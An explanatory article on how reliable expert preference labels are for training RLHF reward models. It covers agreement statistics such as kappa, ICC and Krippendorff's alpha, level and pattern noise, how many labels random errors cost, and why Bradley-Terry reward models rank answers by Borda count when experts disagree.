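# When expert preference labels are too unreliable to train reward models on

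## Preference labels, reward models and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and this recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds the method's roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to two 2011 papers that independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

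Early public datasets relied on crowdworkers and volunteers. For harder subjects, developers now pay people with credentials. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required a relevant degree for judging science answers and work experience for judging code. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, although these companies had the strongest models. Developers can often do without expert judgments where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and competitive programming. A program can't check a treatment plan or a legal memo in this way, so developers have to rely on the expert's verdict, and it matters a good deal whether a second expert would have reached the same one. People commonly expect experts to agree about factual errors and differ about overall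 quality. Whether they do depends in part on what exactly the experts had to judge and which measure of agreement the researchers chose.

### From one expert's choice to a trained model

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes 470 comparisons involving AMIE, a research chatbot from Google that interviews patients by text and proposes treatment. In each comparison, a clinician read a short case description, a dialogue up to the patient's latest message, and two candidate replies, one from AMIE and one from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model. In an invented example, the patient has just written that a violent headache came on within a minute. Reply A tells her to go to an emergency department now. Reply B is warmer, asks about fever and a stiff neck, and advises emergency care if the pain gets worse. The clinician picks A. The label consists of the case,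 the two replies and the choice of A, but not the clinician's reasons. Some projects, including that of Wang and colleagues, also ask for a sentence or two of justification, but the standard training formula does not use it.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. It reads the case and one reply and returns a score. To connect scores with choices, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

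P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

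Training consists of making the observed choices probable. For each label the developer computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater in fact made. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the clinician picked A and 1.31 when she picked B. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so as to widen or narrow the lead, and it pushes harder the less the model expected the label. (This holds for mistaken labels too.)

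AMIE's developers next took 13,104 dialogue prompts. The chatbot wrote replies to them, the reward model scored the replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the chatbot toward replies that scored well. No clinician had to read any of this output. The 470 expert choices could therefore influence the chatbot's replies to thousands of prompts, though the reward model also learned from about 4,000 other comparisons. In 1,573 of those, the developers by default counted an expert's own recommendation as better than AMIE's. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the remaining 2,440.

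The Bradley–Terry formula remains the most common basis for reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of its assumptions that often fail in practice. Preferences must be transitive, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A single number must capture everything that makes a reply good. The probability of a choice must depend only on the difference between the two replies' numbers. Comparisons must be independent of one another and unaffected by who is judging. The assumption about judges causes trouble with experts, because the formula gives reply A the same score, rA, whichever clinician is judging. If three clinicians in four would pick A over B, the best-fitting score for A is about 1.1 points higher than B's, the same result as if every clinician were mildly unsure.

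### Four ways of asking an expert

Instead of choosing between two replies side by side, an expert can see one reply at a time and give it an overall score, say from 1 to 5. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such a score has no fixed point of reference, so the rater must supply one and keep to it across hundreds of items, whereas in a comparison each reply is judged against the other. They therefore consider comparisons easier to give and less prone to bias and inconsistency, though each label carries little information.

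Raters can recover some of that information by also recording how much better the winner is. Wang and colleagues used a six-point scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. Lambert reports that most developers still reduce such scales to a winner and a loser before training. He adds that the winner need not be correct. Both responses may contain the same error, and the label will still mark one of them as preferred.

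A rubric splits the judgment up by giving raters a written list of criteria, or a scale with described levels, for scoring an answer. To compare AMIE with primary care physicians, Google's researchers had specialists rate each management plan on 15 points, nine of them yes-or-no questions and the rest short scales. The points included whether the plan avoided inappropriate investigations and whether the treatment followed clinical guidelines. Researchers can use the word "preference" loosely. In the same study, they reported how often raters preferred AMIE or the physician on ten further aspects of clinical reasoning, but they derived these preferences from separate five-point ratings and didn't ask raters to choose between the two.

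Finally, an expert can mark factual errors by passing or failing a whole answer or by pointing to where it goes wrong. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collected both error marks and side-by-side choices for the same answers, using experts who cost 250 dollars an hour for some subjects. Error marks can train a reward model without any pairs. What Lambert calls a process reward model learns to predict whether each step in a chain of reasoning is labelled incorrect, neutral or correct.

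An overall score and a side-by-side choice are holistic judgments, because the expert decides privately how much accuracy, tone and completeness count. Rubric criteria and error marks are structured judgments, because someone has separated the questions beforehand. A rubric can still include holistic judgments. For example, one of the 15 points in the AMIE rubric was whether the plan was "overall appropriate".

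### Percent agreement and kappa

Developers seldom publish how well their raters agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement figures in most of their methods sections. The figures that are published use several different measures, and readers cannot convert one into another just by looking at them.

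Percent agreement is the share of items on which raters gave the same verdict. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two therapists agreed on 174 of 200 pairs of counselling replies, or 87%. The trouble is that two people who toss coins will agree on about half of all pairs. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes that into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

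Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in their own usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. If each therapist picked the first reply about as often as the second, chance agreement was 50%, and their 87% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.74.

Weighted kappa measures agreement on scales with several steps and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their six-step comparisons, but this figure describes the dataset after cleaning. They collected three to five verdicts on each pair, kept the three that lay closest together, and dropped the pair if even those three lay far apart. They give this cleaning as one reason the figure is so high. Weighted kappa also counts only a small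 disagreement when one rater finds response 1 slightly better and another finds response 2 slightly better, even though these are opposite labels for a reward model.

A different problem arises when one verdict is much rarer than the other, as one would hope for factual errors. Let two raters each check 100 answers and each flag five as wrong, with two flags in common. Then compare a harder set of questions on which each rater flags half of the answers:

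| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag the answer | 2 | 47 |
| Only the first rater flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither flags it | 92 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the left-hand column, each rater passes 95% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 of the set and both flag 0.05 × 0.05, for a total agreement of 90.5%. They agree on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. A rater who passed every answer without reading it would agree with either of them 95% of the time, more often than they agree with each other, but would have a kappa of zero.

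High agreement can come with a low kappa in real data too. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinarians who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs for a defect that should bar a dog from breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but their kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that both verdicts were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

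Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some of them blame the formula. *Measuring agreement among several raters* relays Kilem Gwet's objection that the chance term is calculated from all ratings, although it is meant to capture only the agreement that comes from chance. An adjusted kappa that ignores how common each verdict is comes to 0.88 in both columns of the table. Kowalska and colleagues recommend it as an aid to interpretation, not as a replacement. For error marks, the low kappa seems more informative than the adjusted one, because a developer would want to train on the flags, and the raters on the left agreed on only two of the eight answers that either of them flagged. It also helps to calculate agreement for each verdict separately. For flags, Kowalska and colleagues double the number that the raters share and divide by the total number of flags the two raters gave, which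 yields 40% on the left and 94% on the right.

The choice of measure alone can determine whether experts appear to agree more about facts than about quality. Suppose the raters with 94% agreement on rare errors agree on 80% of side-by-side choices, where the two verdicts are about equally common. Their percent agreement is higher on errors, but their kappa is higher on preferences (0.60 against 0.37).

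### The intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The usual measure of agreement for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In the common case, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, each rating is the sum of an overall mean, a part that belongs to the item, a part that belongs to the rater, and a remainder. S is the variance (the spread) that comes from real differences between items, R is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the variance of the remainder. The ICC is S divided by the total variance, and it has several forms that differ in what the total includes.

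Absolute agreement, S / (S + R + E), counts differences in strictness between raters as error. Consistency, S / (S + E), leaves them out. If one physician gives four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter colleague gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, consistency is 1.0 while absolute agreement is 0.77. Which measure is appropriate depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, for ratings of photographs, that a constant difference between raters does little harm if only the order is needed, but matters when items are selected above a fixed score. The two physicians would produce identical preference labels, but they would release different answers to patients if the rule were to release everything that scores 4 or more.

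The other distinction is between the reliability of one rater and that of several raters' average. With k raters, the form for averages divides the error by k: S / (S + (R + E) / k). The result is always higher, sometimes much higher. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers graded medical guidelines, and the mean ICC was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four. The gap was larger in *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, where 15 raters scored how well the handler controlled the dog. The ICC was 0.17 for a single rater and 0.75 for the average of all 15. Some pairs of raters tended to give opposite scores, with a correlation as low as −0.66. *Better Together*, a study of how reviewers grade intelligence reports, recommends reporting the form that matches how the ratings will be used.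 For a dataset with one expert verdict per pair of answers, that is the single-rater form. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used.

The ICC also depends on the sample of answers, because S is in the numerator. Suppose R and E add up to 0.5. If the answers range from terrible to excellent and S is 1.5, the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 0.75. If all the answers come from good chatbots and S is only 0.25, the ICC is 0.33, even with the same raters making the same errors. Rare errors have a similar effect on kappa. A low ICC may therefore reflect similarity among the answers as much as disagreement among the experts.

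Krippendorff's alpha covers both kinds of data. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it allows any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing ratings. It can also fall below zero. Jafari and colleagues, who had three psychiatrists rate chatbot answers, report an alpha of −0.20 on one of their rating factors. Alpha has the same problem with rare verdicts as kappa. In the example with 100 answers, its values are also 0.37 and 0.88.

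### Cut-offs

Researchers use fixed thresholds to interpret these coefficients. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* quotes the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's thresholds, under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.67 and 0.80.

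These cut-offs are all conventions. The lowest acceptable value was 0.60 in the CT study, which concerns the repair of broken heel bones, and 0.70 in the search-dog study, while Jafari and colleagues took 0.40 as the usual minimum. By Cicchetti's labels, the search-dog raters had excellent reliability as a panel but poor reliability individually. Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for kappa "somewhat arbitrary", and the example of rare errors shows why one threshold cannot suit every dataset. Nobody derived these cut-offs from the performance of reward models, so an ICC just below or above one of them, such as 0.39 or 0.61, does not by itself show whether a set of labels is usable for training.

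### Agreement without correctness

All the measures so far concern reliability, which is whether independent raters give the same items the same verdicts. They don't assess validity, which is whether the verdicts measure what they should. Suppose three physicians check 100 chatbot answers about the dose of a drug. The recommended dose changed last year, and none of the three has heard about the change. They pass the 40 answers that give the old dose and fail the 60 that give the new one. Their kappa is 1 even though all 100 verdicts are wrong. A reward model trained on these verdicts would readily learn to favor the old dose, because nothing in the data contradicts it.

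Raters can also share a weakness unrelated to outdated knowledge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and if most labelers do so, they will agree. Telling every rater to prefer the longer answer could likewise push agreement close to 100%. Agreement can therefore be high even when raters apply the wrong criterion, so anyone who uses a rubric to raise kappa still has to show that its criteria are the right ones.

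Low reliability is hard to interpret because disagreement between experts may not mean that one of them is wrong. If two physicians contradict each other about the current dose, at least one of them is wrong, and a third source can settle which. If one wants the patient with the sudden headache in an ambulance and the other would first ask two more questions, there may be no such source, and both may have good reasons.

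## What unreliable labels do to a learned reward, in theory

Two experts can agree on every rubric score for two answers and still prefer different answers. Suppose they score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for warmth, and their scores match. One expert gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2, while the other weights them equally.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
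| Accuracy | 5 | 4 |
| Warmth | 2 | 4 |
| Overall, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The experts agree on all four scores but produce opposite preference labels. The two answers tie when accuracy carries two thirds of the weight, so an expert who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 would also disagree with a colleague who gives it 0.6, although their priorities are almost the same. A developer can't tell from the label that the experts disagreed about weights, not facts.

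This arithmetic offers one explanation of why experts might agree about facts but differ about quality. It applies only when each answer is better than the other in some respect. If answer 1 were both more accurate and warmer, every weighting would favor it. Experts can also give different scores for accuracy or warmth and still prefer the same answer. One may give answer 1 a 5 for accuracy and another a 3, but both will choose it if each scores answer 2 lower on both accuracy and warmth.

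In judgment analysis, psychologists can estimate an expert's weights without asking for them. They collect the expert's verdicts on many cases and fit a formula that predicts the verdicts from the features of each case. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variance of an expert's verdicts into a systematic part, which such a formula captures, and an unsystematic part, which it does not. If the two experts in the table always applied their weights exactly, their verdicts would have no unsystematic variance, but they would still disagree, however carefully they worked.

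### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Doherty and colleagues connect this division to the vocabulary of *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview about the book, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". Bias is the average error of many judgments, and noise is the spread of those errors. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise how the quantities add up:

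mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between strict and lenient judges. Wahid and colleagues give an example from radiation oncology, in which one doctor consistently draws larger treatment areas than a colleague. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, as when two doctors differ only on certain kinds of tumor. The squares of level noise and pattern noise add up to the square of system noise, so the larger of the two contributes much more to the total. If level noise is 0.5 points on a rating scale and pattern noise is 1.2 points, system noise is 1.3 points, and removing all the level noise would only reduce it to 1.2.

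Pattern noise includes occasion noise, which comes from passing conditions such as fatigue or time pressure. Doherty and colleagues write squared pattern noise as the sum of squared stable pattern noise and squared occasion noise. The disagreement between the experts with different weights is stable pattern noise. If one of them chose answer 1 in the morning and answer 2 in the evening, that would be occasion noise. Separating the two requires an expert to judge the same pair twice, so a single label from each expert is not enough.

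Calling differences between experts "unwanted" assumes that a developer should want every expert to give warmth the same weight, and it is not clear that this is so. Measured pattern noise still includes all such differences, even those the experts could defend.

Measuring pattern noise also takes some care, because cases really do differ from one another. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, had people label statements for tests of AI systems. They calculate level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, which is zero if everybody labels alike. Their first measure of pattern noise comes to 0.49 even when all annotators call the same 60 sentences plausible and the same 40 implausible. They therefore add another measure that is zero under perfect agreement. (It would also be zero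 if the annotators split in the same proportion on every sentence.)

The balance between level and pattern noise varies between projects. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) attribute only 2.4% of the variance in physicians' verdicts on medical AI answers to differences in strictness. They interpret the residual 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise, but their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual must also include real differences between answers.

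### Why strictness cancels in a comparison

For preference labels, level noise does much less harm than pattern noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, use a version of the ICC's rating model that splits the remainder into two terms. For chatbot answers, it reads:

score = overall mean + quality of the answer + strictness of the rater + this rater's response to this answer + momentary error

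When one rater scores two answers and the developer subtracts one score from the other, the overall mean and the rater's strictness drop out:

difference in scores = difference in quality + difference in the rater's responses to the two answers + difference in momentary errors

The rater picks the answer with the higher score, so being equally strict with both answers doesn't change the label. An ICC for absolute agreement still counts differences in strictness between raters as error. Suppose, in the notation used earlier, that the variance from real differences between answers is S = 1, the variance from strictness is R = 2, and the remaining variance is E = 1. The ICC is then 0.25 for absolute agreement and 0.5 for consistency. A developer who rejected the raters because of the 0.25 would be rejecting them largely for differences in strictness, which don't affect their comparisons.

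Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both coefficients and reporting both when they differ, because a gap between them indicates that some raters are stricter than others. Jafari and colleagues report the absolute-agreement form, which for their three psychiatrists was 0.269 across all factors and 0.087 on the worst one. Those figures may therefore understate how well the psychiatrists would have agreed on comparisons.

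A rater's strictness cancels out only if the same person judges both answers and is equally strict with each. If a strict physician scores answer 1, a lenient one scores answer 2, and the developer builds a pair from the two scores, the difference in strictness biases the label. If a psychiatrist marks down only answers that lack a disclaimer, the penalty doesn't cancel when just one of the two answers has one. And if a lenient rater gives both answers the top score, the scores can't be used to rank them, although the same rater might well have picked a winner if shown the two side by side.

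### From a reliability coefficient to a rate of agreement

Developers of reward models need to know how often two experts would choose the same answer, and an ICC does not state this directly. Under certain assumptions it can be worked out. Take two answers at random and let each of two raters form a private score for both. Each rater's label depends on whether the first score minus the second is positive or negative, and the raters agree when their differences have the same sign. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the raters' errors are independent, the two differences correlate at r = S / (S + E), the consistency coefficient. The probability of agreement is then

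a = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. This is a restatement of a relation that Richard Greiner published in 1909. van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach*, give it in terms of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two raters order alike minus the share that they order differently. For normal data, tau is (2/π) arcsin(r). Since tau is also a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, the formula for a follows.

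Two raters can disagree on many pairs even when reliability is high. When r is 0.27, they order 59% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on 72% of pairs requires an r of about 0.64. Even at 0.80, which Cicchetti classifies as excellent, the raters disagree on one pair in five.

According to *Comparison of correlation-based measures of concordance in terms of asymptotic variance* (2020), the relation between tau and r holds beyond the normal distribution, for a wider class of joint distributions with elliptical copulas. Raters may also stretch or compress the scale in their own ways, because tau depends only on the order of the scores, but r must then be the correlation between their private scores. Calculating r from whole-number ratings between 1 and 5 gives only an approximation.

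Two further conditions matter more in practice. First, the pairs must be drawn at random from the same pool of answers used to calculate r. If a developer selects pairs that are hard to tell apart, agreement will be lower. Second, experts who see two answers side by side must choose the one they would have scored higher separately. Sibony argues in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones, since people understand a grade such as "outstanding" differently. Part of that advantage arises because differences in strictness cancel out, which the formula already includes. If direct comparison also reduces the other errors, real agreement will exceed the calculated rate.

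### What random errors cost

A wrong label need not spoil a reward model if other labels outweigh it. To see how many extra labels this takes, suppose that one answer in every pair is truly better and that each rater names the wrong one with probability e. Errors strike all pairs equally often, and one rater's errors have nothing to do with another's. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

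a = (1 − e)² + e²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². Each rater therefore errs on about 17% of pairs when agreement is 72%, and on about 29% when agreement is 59%.

Now let some feature of an answer, such as a clear warning about side effects, make it the better one in 60% of pairs. With perfect labels, answers with the warning win 10 points more often than half the time. Random errors shrink this margin by the factor 1 − 2e, to 6.6 points at 72% agreement and 4.2 points at 59%. The reward model has to detect the smaller margin against the same background of chance. The uncertainty of a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed. In general, the requirement grows by 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is the same as

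1 / (2a − 1)

At 72% agreement, a developer needs about 2.3 times as many labels as with error-free raters, and at 59% about 5.8 times as many. If each answer is equally likely to win, 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, is also the kappa of the raters' choices, so at a kappa of 0.17 a label is worth about 17% of a perfect one. The 470 expert comparisons collected for AMIE would be worth about 80 perfect labels if the clinicians' choices had that kappa.

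| Consistency r | Agreement on a random pair | Kappa of the choices | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.06 | 16 times |
| 0.27 | 59% | 0.17 | 5.8 times |
| 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 | 3.0 times |
| 0.64 | 72% | 0.44 | 2.3 times |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.59 | 1.7 times |

Random errors also narrow the gaps between learned scores. If perfect raters would prefer reply A 95% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of three points. With an error rate of 29%, A wins only 69% of the time and its lead falls to 0.8. But as long as the error rate e is below one half, the better reply still wins more often than it loses, and this can be detected with enough labels.

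The last column of the table uses a cruder model than the second, because it assumes that obvious pairs are as easy to get wrong as close ones. In the normal model, errors are concentrated on close pairs, where they do less damage. A small advantage in quality in that model shifts raters' choices in proportion to the advantage divided by the spread of the differences they perceive. Errors widen that spread by a factor of 1/√r, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/r, which is 3.7 times as many at r = 0.27 and 1.6 times as many at r = 0.64. The true multiple for a given set of experts may be anywhere near these figures, depending on which pairs they get wrong.

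Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a dangerous way. When raters share a bias, the formula gives a low penalty even if all their labels point in the wrong direction. The calculation also covers only the information in the labels, not how well a particular training run uses it. Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low rates of random noise badly degraded reward models.

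### Averaging several experts

Instead of collecting more pairs, a developer can ask several experts about each answer and average their scores. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula is another way of writing the ICC for averages, and it can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed for a target reliability. Reaching 0.80 takes 4(1 − r)/r raters, where r is the reliability of a single rater. That is about 11 raters when r is 0.27 and about 42 when r is 0.087, and few projects could afford 42 psychiatrists for every answer.

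Fewer raters may be needed if only the order of the answers matters. In the earlier example, with S = 1, R = 2 and E = 1, 12 raters are needed based on the absolute agreement of 0.25, but only four based on the consistency of 0.5. These calculations assume that all raters are equally reliable and their errors are independent. Sibony therefore advises organisations to have people write down their judgments separately before anyone combines them. Experts who discuss an answer first will agree more, but averaging will then remove less error because they will share some of it.

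For training, collecting several opinions on one pair may not be the best use of the experts' time. Suppose that three raters each have an error rate of 29%. If all three judge the same pair and the majority decides, the resulting label is wrong 21% of the time, and by the formula for random errors it is worth 0.35 of a perfect label. If each judges a different pair, the three labels are together worth 0.52 of a perfect label. It is therefore better to label more pairs when new pairs are cheap and the experts' time is the main expense. This doesn't apply to a test set, where each verdict has to be right. In any case, some pairs have to go to more than one expert so that the developer can measure agreement.

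Averaging removes individual raters' quirks, but it doesn't determine which weights are right. Suppose half of a large panel weights accuracy and warmth at 0.8 and 0.2, and the other half weights them equally. The average score is 3.95 for answer 1 and 4.0 for answer 2. With enough raters, answer 2 wins almost every time, although half the panel prefers answer 1 by 0.4 points. The result is reliable only in the sense that another large panel with the same mix of views would reach the same compromise.

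### When experts rank the answers differently

Preference labels make this difficulty worse because they record which reply was preferred but not by how much. For example, a patient who asks about starting a drug might get three replies. Reply X tells the patient to start today, reply Y recommends starting after a blood test, and reply Z refers the patient to a specialist without recommending anything. 60% of the experts rank the replies X, Y, Z, and the other 40%, who are more cautious, rank them Y, Z, X. Every expert ranks the replies consistently and without mistakes.

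Reply X beats Y by 60% to 40% and beats Z by the same margin, so a majority prefers it to each alternative. All experts prefer Y to Z. A voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda nevertheless puts Y first. In the form that matters here, the Borda count of a reply is the average share of experts who prefer it to each of the others:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count |
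|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula has to merge conflicting preferences, it gives the higher score to the reply with the higher Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the much older identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

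Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training lowers the loss until no small change in any score would lower it further. At that point, a reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted win rate rises whenever the reply's own score rises, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

For the three replies, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. These scores predict that 58% of experts would choose Y over X, but only 40% actually would. A reward model with one score per reply cannot reproduce all three results at once, and it scores Y above X because every expert prefers Y to Z.

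The later stage of training can enlarge this small lead. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the tuned language model produces each reply with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. If the original model wrote X and Y equally often, a β of 1 would make Y 1.4 times as frequent as X, and a β of 10 would make it 21 times as frequent.

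Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the developer wanted. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly rejects, and Y fits that description because no expert ranks it last. Patients might well be safer with the blood test. Critics usually object that the rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents. Another objection, for expert labels, is that the compromise results from the loss function rather than anyone's decision. A developer who believes the model has learned what most experts prefer is mistaken about X and Y.

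### The assumptions behind the Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the theorem for an ideal case with unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. They add a small penalty on large scores so that a best solution exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty and reaches the same conclusion. Dropping the other assumptions can change which answer scores higher.

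The learned scores shift if the developer shows experts some pairs more often than others. If experts compare X with Y exactly twice as often as they compare each of them with Z, the fitted scores of X and Y are equal. If the share of X–Y comparisons rises further, X scores higher. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point for conflicting annotators, using an example in which no reply wins a majority against every other. This happens when, for instance, three equal groups rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the experts then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three Borda counts are 0.5, so any order in the learned scores comes from how often each pair is shown.

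Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that each version counts as a separate opponent. Adding a paraphrase of Z to the original three replies raises Y's Borda count from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves X at 0.60, although the experts' preferences have not changed.

Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, so X now comes first, but the training data no longer show that 40% of the experts ranked X last.

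*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each pair in the dataset has only one label. But the majority for each pair is then just the one expert who labelled it, and there is a 40% chance that the expert who labelled X against Y was a cautious one. Reward models also generalise across similar questions, which different experts will have labelled, so the conflict may reappear there even if no pair has two labels.

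Assuming that a model can score every answer separately is another idealisation, because real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues (2024) in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Everyone prefers one candidate to an almost identical one, but the best-fitting model ranks the two the wrong way round. When scores are restricted in this way, a reward model is not guaranteed to follow experts' preferences even if the experts all agree.

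### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, their mood that day, and their own interpretation of the instructions. When developers merge labels collected for different purposes, the objective each rater had in mind is also hidden context. The theorem applies to all of these. In the example of the three replies, the hidden context is whether the expert belongs to the cautious group.

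Some hidden context doesn't change how a learned reward ranks answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores rank answers by their average value to the raters if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary momentary error can meet this condition. The simple random errors discussed earlier also preserve the ranking, because they turn each Borda count B into e + (1 − 2e)B, which only moves the counts toward one half.

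Stable differences between experts usually break the condition, because they affect some answers more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial example with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an alternative at its number. From 0.8 upward, half the raters value it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so the average is still its number. The model's learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values. The definition of the Borda count gives a disputed alternative with an average value of 0.9 the same count as an undisputed one worth 0.4. Under these conditions, the reward model heavily penalises answers that divide raters.

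A learned reward can also neglect a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from a paragraph about the grant and 20% gain ten, the paragraph is worth 1.2 units on average, yet four labels in five count against it. The same could happen with a warning that most physicians find tedious but a few know to be vital for a rare group of patients. Giving more weight to strong preferences is not always wise either, and they note that catering to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

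More labels of the same type do not help, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from anonymous comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data. Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% who favor X falsely labelled Z as better than Y, Y's count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and X would win. An expert who feels strongly about a reply and knows how developers use the labels could do this without ever giving an implausible verdict.

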